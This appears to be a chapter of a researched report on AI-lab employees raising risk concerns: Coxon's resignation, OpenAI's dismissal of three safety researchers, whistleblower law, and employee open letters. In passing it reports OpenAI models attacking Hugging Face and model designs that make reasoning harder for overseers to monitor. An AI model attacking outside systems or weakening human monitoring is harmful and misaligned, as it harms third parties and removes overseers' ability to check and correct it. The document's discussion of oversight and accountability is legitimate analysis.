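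He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to build it first. He called this "a hubristic gamble" that a private company should not start on its own. He also thought that pacing agreements between American labs had become more realistic since the Hugging Face attack, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

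Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which he said helped colleagues justify pushing ahead.

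In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a former employee of both companies said that people at Anthropic debated AI's risks openly. He said OpenAI was more guarded, partly because leaks made candid discussion difficult. Before leaving Anthropic, he talked to many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course was dangerous. He thought they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, accepting that the race was happening and trying to make their own work as safe as they could. He did not describe making a formal complaint, and it is hard to see what he could have included in one, since Anthropic's procedures are for judging particular models and he objected to the company's strategy.

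Coxon's case therefore complicates the research on speaking up. He seems to have had both the psychological safety that Edmondson found valuable and colleagues who largely agreed with him, but he had no way to turn their agreement into a decision.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, so he received no equity, which only starts to vest after six. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Giving up that equity is good evidence that his warning was sincere and not a way of advertising how powerful the technology is, as sceptics often suspect, but it doesn't show that he was right. He still has equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry, though calling for a ban would not obviously help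 that interest.

### Two colleagues agree in public

Coxon's resignation differed most from earlier ones in that people who still worked at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Hubinger did so within a day. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a thread in a personal capacity. Nolan reports that Marks said developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers had methods that could nudge an AI towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align one.

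Hubinger and Marks know the technical work well and had more to lose by speaking than someone who had already resigned. Their agreement with Coxon about the danger makes it hard to dismiss him as one disaffected employee, but neither of them drew his conclusion about what to do.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was a personal judgement, and that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. One route to a disaster can't be more likely than all the routes together, so the wording evidently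 affected the answers.

### What followed

Anthropic had not responded as a company when The Next Web published its article on 9 September. Three days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes him as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but notes that he still planned to keep building. Coxon and Amodei seem to disagree mainly about what would happen if a careful lab stopped, as Ruth and Daniel did in the earlier example.

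Altman and Musk also said within days that development needed to slow. Three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, along with former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, quotes him as saying it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's, which sounds far less pessimistic, because the two were estimating different things. For example, if the chance of losing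 control were 55% and one such case in five ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 11%.

The council also questioned AI companies at the hearing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the council that the company welcomed "smart regulation". Menin asked the representatives to quantify the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI declined, saying that a 1% chance of catastrophe was no more acceptable than 20%, and that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's standard is nevertheless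 demanding, and an OpenAI employee who thinks a training run fails to meet it can now quote that testimony.

It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter about pacing that month, and Pachocki's essay came out two days before Coxon resigned. Executives were already moving towards calling for a slowdown. Coxon did bring the subject to a much larger audience. paddo counted 169 million views of his posts, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had. Fortune (2026) attributes part of the difference in response to Hubinger's public support.

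There is less evidence that the resignations changed what the labs built. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. At the time of the New York hearing, Izaguirre still described Congress as inactive, and President Trump had signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps.

### Who is left

Resignations also change the makeup of the group that stays. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 employees are seriously worried about risk, and 10 of those 20 leave. The worried share falls from 20% to about 11% (10 of 90), though nobody who stayed has changed their mind. This pattern fits Hirschman's account of parents leaving a declining school.

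| What happens after the 10 leave | Worried staff | All staff | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab replaces nobody | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| It hires 10 people, 2 of them worried | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| It hires 10 people, all of them worried | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| It replaces nobody, but 8 remaining colleagues become worried | 18 | 90 | 20% |

Ordinary hiring barely raises the share of worried staff, which goes only from 11% to 12% if recruits are as likely to be worried as the original staff were. A lab that grew from 90 people to 200 would need 30 of its 110 recruits, or 27%, to be worried to return to its original share. That could happen if the lab was expanding its safety teams or had a reputation that attracted worried people.

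Public attention could work faster, because it would need to persuade only eight of the 80 unworried colleagues. A resignation could plausibly do that by leading people to discuss a risk they had avoided thinking about. It could also deter worried applicants, which would make the hiring problem worse.

The loss matters most in small meetings. If a lab chooses three reviewers at random, the chance that at least one is worried falls from 49% to 30% after the 10 leave. Even one dissenter can improve a small group's decision, so losing the only one could make it worse. But labs don't choose reviewers at random, and a few worried people in the right jobs could improve a decision more than many elsewhere.

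Coxon's and Marks's accounts are consistent with worried people moving between labs. OpenAI lost safety researchers to Anthropic in 2021 and again in 2024, and Coxon, who worked at both, found far more concern at Anthropic. Marks says senior employees there are the most concerned, which suggests that worried people have not all resigned. But these are two people's impressions, and Anthropic's founding purpose alone could explain the difference. A lab could measure the effect of resignations by running an anonymous survey about risk every year and comparing the earlier answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

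### The argument over leaving

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked others to do the same. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Chief executives are under pressure from shareholders and competitors, and he does not expect regulation to arrive in time. He rejects the claim that America must build the technology before China, and each company's belief that it alone would use it morally, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely.

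He also doubts that people inside labs can judge their own position well. For years, he writes, he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe he could continue the work he loved. Someone who feels sure they do more good by staying at a lab might be making the same mistake.

Bengio is open about having an interest in whether researchers leave. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says that it and similar groups lack "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, so he can offer an alternative to the researchers he criticizes. He also acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

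The best argument for staying starts from that concession. The public learns about a dangerous model when a company chooses to disclose it, while an employee may see a strange test result the day it appears. Someone has to write the Capabilities Report and decide whether an alarm is false, and if the most worried people leave those jobs, less worried people will do them. In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, five of the 16 employees at first disagreed with the rest. If those five had already resigned, the other 11 would have been unanimous, Anthropic would have had no one to follow up with, and METR would have had less reason to look closely at the survey.

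Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He chose to join METR because he thought a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

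Benton's choice avoids part of the dilemma, because an outside evaluator can use what a former employee knows about how labs work. But that knowledge goes out of date, and METR sees only what companies let it see. METR will also learn more from those companies if somebody inside is willing to answer its questions candidly.

The departures give each side some evidence. Leike's supports Bengio, since he co-led a team that OpenAI had publicly promised computing power and could not get it from within. So does Kokotajlo's, because his refusal to sign ended a policy that had applied to employees for years. Paul Christiano will have more authority over OpenAI on its nonprofit's board than he had as an employee. But when Leike left, OpenAI disbanded his team instead of appointing a new leader, so anyone who believed in the team's work had reason to wish he had stayed. And Hubinger showed that a senior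 researcher can say publicly that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence and keep working there.

Whether a resignation slows the race between AI labs depends on where the researcher goes. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic created another competitor, and a researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another may only change which company is ahead.

Bengio's advice also seems stronger for people in jobs like Coxon's than for the safety staff his title mentions. A lab slows down a little when it loses someone who makes models more capable, but if a safety researcher leaves, it may lose a test or a monitoring system without slowing down at all. A safety researcher's decision should therefore depend heavily on whether anyone acts on the work. A researcher whose findings have delayed a release has good reason to stay, much more than one whose requests leaders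 have turned down for a year, as they reportedly did with Leike's team.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these experiences is more common, because the people who resign in protest are the ones who make news. An employee who is content with the lab's precautions has nothing to announce, and one who objects and wins usually goes back to work. The public knows about the OpenAI safety committee's two requests for a delay only because Zico Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit. If a researcher prompted either request, nobody outside the company knows who it was.

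## When a lab dismisses a safety researcher, how can retaliation be told from misconduct?

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, but Balesni believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Retaliation means punishing someone because they raised a concern. It can be hard to recognise because an employee can raise a good concern and also break a rule, and a company can use a real breach as an excuse to remove a critic. Proving that the researcher was right about the risk, or that they broke the rule, therefore doesn't establish whether the dismissal was retaliation.

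### The legal test

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone for almost any reason, even an unfair one, unless a law forbids that reason. Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Many of them, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud and California's general whistleblower law, divide a case into two stages.

In the first stage, the employee has to prove three things:

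- They made a protected report, meaning one whose subject and recipient the law covers.
- The employer punished them, for example by dismissing or demoting them.
- The report contributed to the punishment, which normally requires that the people who decided on it knew about the report.

An employee suing for retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley only has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not, and the employee's report need not be the main reason for the punishment. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

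In the second stage, the employer can still win by proving with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This higher standard means roughly "highly probable".

Suppose Ruth reports that her lab has broken a safety law, and two weeks later the lab dismisses her for copying a confidential file to her own laptop. The jurors think it 60% likely that her report contributed to the dismissal, which is enough for the first stage. They also think it 65% likely that the lab would have dismissed her over the file anyway. The lab would win if it only had to show that this was more likely than not, but it has to show that it was highly probable. The law sets no exact figure for that, but 65% is probably too low, so Ruth would probably win.

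This test will sometimes protect people who deserved to lose their jobs. The best reason to accept this is that the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Some other US laws instead require the employee to prove that the punishment would not have happened without the report.

For AI researchers, the hardest part of a retaliation claim is often showing that the law protects what they reported. Whistleblower laws have traditionally protected reports of illegal conduct. California's general law covers such reports when made to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A researcher who tells a manager that a legal training run is reckless may have no protection under it, and one who tells a friend at a nonprofit is even less likely to be protected. Newer AI laws protect some warnings about catastrophic danger, though not for every employee.

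### Evidence that outsiders can look for

People outside the company can't demand its emails, but they can look at timing. If a researcher raises one concern a year, an unrelated dismissal has about a one in 12 chance of coming within a month after it. If her job involves raising concerns every month, any dismissal will come within a month of one. Timing is therefore weaker evidence for a safety researcher than for most employees. It may be more useful to know when the lab began investigating her and what had happened just before.

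It also matters whether the lab had written the rule down beforehand and whether it punishes other people who break it. Suppose 40% of a lab's employees have broken its rules on sharing information. If managers search the messages of three critics, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one rule-breaker (1 − 0.6³). The breach would be real, but colleagues who had done the same would keep their jobs because nobody searched their messages.

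Written reasons help because a company that records its explanation when it dismisses someone can't easily replace it with a better one later. In court, a changing explanation can be evidence that the official reason is a pretext. An independent investigator also helps, because an investigator who reports to the person under criticism has an incentive to find fault with the critic. But companies run most workplace investigations themselves, so an internal one isn't suspicious on its own.

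### OpenAI's three dismissals

OpenAI's investigation began with a suspected leak. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that the design of OpenAI's Astra model improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

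*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Plenty of people use that setting out of habit, though it looks suspicious. It also deletes messages that might have cleared the sender.

Each of the three has a different account of what happened:

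- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him, aloud but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check on them. He says board members and top executives knew about this work, and that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
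- **Wang** says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to do so for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Much of this comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a week after their dismissal. They deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. They also write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them.

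OpenAI has defended the firings firmly but given few details. It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement calling the policies "clear". In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company refers to a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the researchers for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

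OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That explanation doesn't match the reason Korbak says he heard, in a conversation that ended with a security guard taking his badge. Korbak may have misunderstood or left something out, or OpenAI may have left something out in public. If OpenAI had given him its reason in writing, nobody would have to rely on his memory of the conversation.

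### What the public evidence supports

| Evidence | What is publicly known | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | OpenAI began investigating after a suspected leak | Gives OpenAI an innocent reason to have started |
| A rule written beforehand | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say some were still changing | Could be decisive, but OpenAI has not said which rules they broke |
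| Equal treatment | OpenAI has not said how it treated others who did similar things | Could be decisive |
| Written reasons | Korbak says he received his reason only verbally | Counts against OpenAI's procedure |
| Independent investigator | OpenAI's own security team checked the phones | Weak evidence, because this is common |

No public evidence shows that OpenAI invented the violations, but OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to check that they happened or were serious enough to justify dismissal. The three cases may also differ, since one person could have broken an important rule while another made a harmless mistake. OpenAI describes the three as a group, which makes each case harder to judge.

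A lawsuit for retaliation could fail at the first stage regardless of OpenAI's motives. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe safety research and work with outsiders, but they don't mention a specific complaint that OpenAI had broken a law. The letter came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them. If one of them had made a protected report earlier, the case would be quite different.

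Others at OpenAI did make a complaint of roughly that kind. Constantin describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers said two employees had warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name the two employees, so they may not have been among the three whom OpenAI dismissed.

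The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November. These are the right questions, but the lawmakers went further than the public evidence in calling the researchers "apparent whistleblowers".

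Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because a request to the IT department and a message to the executive would both leave records. For Korbak, the most useful evidence would be his written instructions about METR and METR's copies of its conversations with him. The board members and executives who supposedly knew about Balesni's work could say whether they did. An outside law firm could examine all of this without publishing secrets. OpenAI's board has hired one before, to review Altman's 2023 removal.

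The researchers' letter did not ask OpenAI to give them their jobs back. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, and made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company.
2. It should not make its models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety.
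3. It should support open discussion with outside safety researchers and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI partly met the first two requests in its reply the next day. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, would need to commit to keeping models monitorable. In response to the third, it said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, but an employee could not tell from this what they may send to someone like Greenblatt.

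### Google's dismissals in 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Google told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set out conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's efforts on diversity. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and cited the email. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

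A court would first have had to decide whether Google had punished Gebru. The dispute over her paper also raised the question of whether Google treated her like other researchers. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper overlooked relevant work and that Gebru had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers with a day's notice or less. If so, Google enforced an existing rule selectively, which is a reason to suspect that it objected to the paper's content.

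After Gebru left Google, Mitchell used a script to search her own work email for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her the following month. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

Mitchell may well have broken the rules to document a complaint. US courts sometimes protect employees who copy documents for this purpose, depending on how relevant the documents are, how the employee obtained them and who else sees them. Copying a few emails about the complaint and giving them to a lawyer is much easier to defend than taking a large collection that includes colleagues' personal details.

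Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes Gebru's dismissal as part of a pattern in which technology companies hire idealistic people to prevent harm, gradually lose interest in the work, and eliminate the team in a reorganisation once its members speak out. A company might have ordinary reasons for each of these steps, so the pattern can't show that a particular dismissal was retaliation.

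### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. The Information first reported the dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in a podcast interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*.

By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against espionage, especially by China, were too weak. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. Investigators later went through his communications and asked him about his team's loyalty to the company. When OpenAI dismissed him, he says, he was told that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned.

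OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked information by sending a brainstorming document to three outside researchers about six months earlier. He says that he had removed the confidential parts and that such sharing was normal. By his account, the only confidential material OpenAI pointed to was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which matched his team's public goals. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation, because he could not remember everyone he had sent the document to.

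OpenAI disputed that his memo led to his dismissal. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". She said the company disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

If somebody at OpenAI did tell him that the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned, that is the strongest evidence of retaliation in any of these cases. It would show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and it would undermine the defence that OpenAI would have dismissed him anyway. But the only public evidence for it is his own account, which a record of the meeting, or testimony from someone else who attended, could confirm or refute.

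Like the researchers dismissed in 2026, he was dismissed after an investigation into leaks and said that his contact with outsiders was normal at the company. OpenAI may be using its information rules against critics, or safety researchers may break those rules more often because they talk to outsiders more. To tell which, one would have to know how OpenAI treats product or sales staff who share similar material.

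### Two more recent disputes

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is suing the company in a California state court. Kim says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety in developing its chatbot, Grok, and that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned safety presentation, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If his complaints concerned breaches of the law, they are closer to the kind of report the law typically protects than anything the three OpenAI researchers have described. The lawsuit may also require xAI to produce evidence of its reasons for firing him.

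Early in 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can judge very little about the case. If the colleague did complain, OpenAI has a duty to protect his privacy too, so its silence about the details is easier to defend than it would be in a dispute over documents.

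### Why labs need to keep some things secret

A lab has good reasons to punish some leaks severely. A thief who obtained a trained model could run it without its safeguards. A leaked design could spread a dangerous method, and OpenAI's three researchers feared something like this. If one company learns that a rival improved its model by making the reasoning harder to read, it will be tempted to do the same.

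The threat from insiders is also real. Weeks before the October dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, Free Press Journal reports. Aschenbrenner himself had argued that OpenAI was too easy to spy on. Unauthorised access to an executive's inbox could also be serious even without a bad motive, because the inbox may contain job applications, medical information or complaints from colleagues.

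Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 against an open letter that asked labs to tolerate some disclosures of confidential information about risk. As thezvi quotes him, Achiam thought such disclosures could be "outright dangerous", however well meant. He said that lab leaders had long let employees worry about AI in public as long as they didn't share confidential information. If safety staff shared it whenever they saw fit, colleagues might stop telling them things. A lab might then keep its most worried researchers away from its most dangerous projects.

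Achiam's rule is sensible if everyone knows what counts as confidential. Mowshowitz doubted that it was the only red line. Aschenbrenner thought he had followed the rule by removing sensitive details from his document, and Balesni says he also removed such details from his own.

### How a justified dismissal can still silence people

Suppose Priya wants to ask an outside expert why her lab's monitoring system missed several attacks in a rehearsal. She plans to leave out anything confidential. The lab has just dismissed one of her colleagues, who had given model designs to a friend, but has told staff only that he "mishandled sensitive information".

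Priya now thinks there is a 5% chance that her own call would get her fired. If that meant losing $1 million in pay and shares, the call would have an expected cost to her of $50,000, while most of the benefit would go to other people. So she doesn't call, even if she thinks her colleague deserved to go. If the lab had explained that he had handed over designs, she would have known that her conversation was nothing like his.

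The three researchers fear that something close to this is happening at OpenAI. They write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and Wang warned her former colleagues that "you could be next". The three have an interest in presenting their dismissals this way, and nobody has published a survey showing that OpenAI's staff have become more cautious. But people often learn the unwritten rules of speaking up from what happens to others, so the fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

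A lab can reduce this damage without revealing its secrets. It could publish a rule that lists what employees may discuss with outside researchers, who can approve anything else, and whether employees may use disappearing messages. After a dismissal, it could tell staff which part of the rule the person broke and what to do instead. Lawyers may object that this exposes the company to a defamation claim, and the dismissed person may not want colleagues to know. But the lab can clarify the rule without naming anyone. It should do so before the next dismissal, because employees who decide against making a call like Priya's are unlikely to tell their managers.

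## What can employees change by signing letters together?

An employee who, like Priya, won't risk calling an outside expert may still sign a letter with a thousand colleagues. A lab could hardly dismiss that many people, though it can dismiss three researchers and carry on. Employees of AI companies have signed joint letters several times since 2018, with very uneven results.

### Four letters

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 signatures. The total later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose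 development of machine-learning software*. Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that some employees resigned.

Google chose not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, so the signers initially got most of what they wanted. But the contractor Palantir took over the work, as Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

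Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with pay that someone has already earned.
2. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an expert independent organisation.
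3. They should let current and former employees raise concerns with the public too, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

Joshua Achiam's objection to tolerating leaks applies to the last of these. The signers did accept that employees should try a good anonymous process first, once one existed.

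Only seven of the 13 signers gave their names, and all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Platformer complained that the signers gave few details about what the companies had done wrong, but the confidentiality agreements they were objecting to kept them from giving such details. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee. That reply fell well short of accepting the letter's four principles. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms the month before the letter, so the letter didn't cause that change.

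In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse as well. When the letter had just over 450 signers, about half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By March it had nearly 900, Fortune (2026) reported.

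After OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal that allowed all lawful uses, its head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google reached its own deal that spring, although close to 600 employees had signed another letter against it. Lawyers and academics who spoke to Nolan thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's.

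OpenAI made a larger concession than Google, although according to Lovely just over 100 OpenAI employees eventually signed, compared with nearly 1,000 at Google. OpenAI also had angry customers to worry about, which may have mattered more than the letter.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government, rather than the signers' employers, to back an international effort to create the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter appeared on 28 July, days after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public. It had a thousand signers that day (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*), 1,134 slightly later (The Next Web, 2026, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI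 development*).

| Letter | Request | Signers | Risk in signing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven (2018) | Google should leave the project and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 Google employees | Opposing their employer's contract | Google left; another company took the work |
| A Right to Warn (2024) | AI companies should accept four principles | 13 current and former employees, six of them anonymous | Retaliation, or a breach of confidentiality terms | OpenAI pointed to its existing channels |
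| We Will Not Be Divided (2026) | Google and OpenAI should refuse two military uses | Nearly 900 by March, many of them anonymous | Opposing a deal their employer was negotiating | Both companies made deals; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | The US government should support tools for pacing | 1,324 by 2 August, including executives | Low at companies that endorsed it | Several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, for reasons that may have little to do with the letter |

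### When the boss signs too

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies then endorsed the petition in statements reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

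Employees who sign a letter against their own management take a risk, so their signatures are good evidence that they disagree. The number of signatures is roughly a minimum for how many employees disagree, because others may agree with the letter but keep quiet. A letter that the chief executive has also signed is much weaker evidence of dissent, because an employee might sign it out of conviction or because the boss did. Such a letter does show, as Pachocki's essay later did, that worry about risk reaches the top of the company.

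The wording also allowed people to sign for very different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while another OpenAI signer was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). thezvi thinks this breadth was deliberate and wise, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, accused the signers of "softpedaling". Because the signers' views differed so much, the letter can't show how many employees think their own lab is moving too fast.

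The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had a simpler complaint about the signers: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer with Daniel's argument about rivals. Sinofsky's complaint has some force against Amodei, who can stop a training run, but much less against a researcher who can't.

Meta employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with their chief executive, while Anthropic employees who signed the same text were agreeing with theirs. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

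It is hard to compare companies by their signature counts. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. They may reflect how worried people were, but also how safe it was to sign and whom the organisers had reached. Even at Anthropic, about 90% of staff hadn't signed, so not signing is a poor sign of opposition to the letter.

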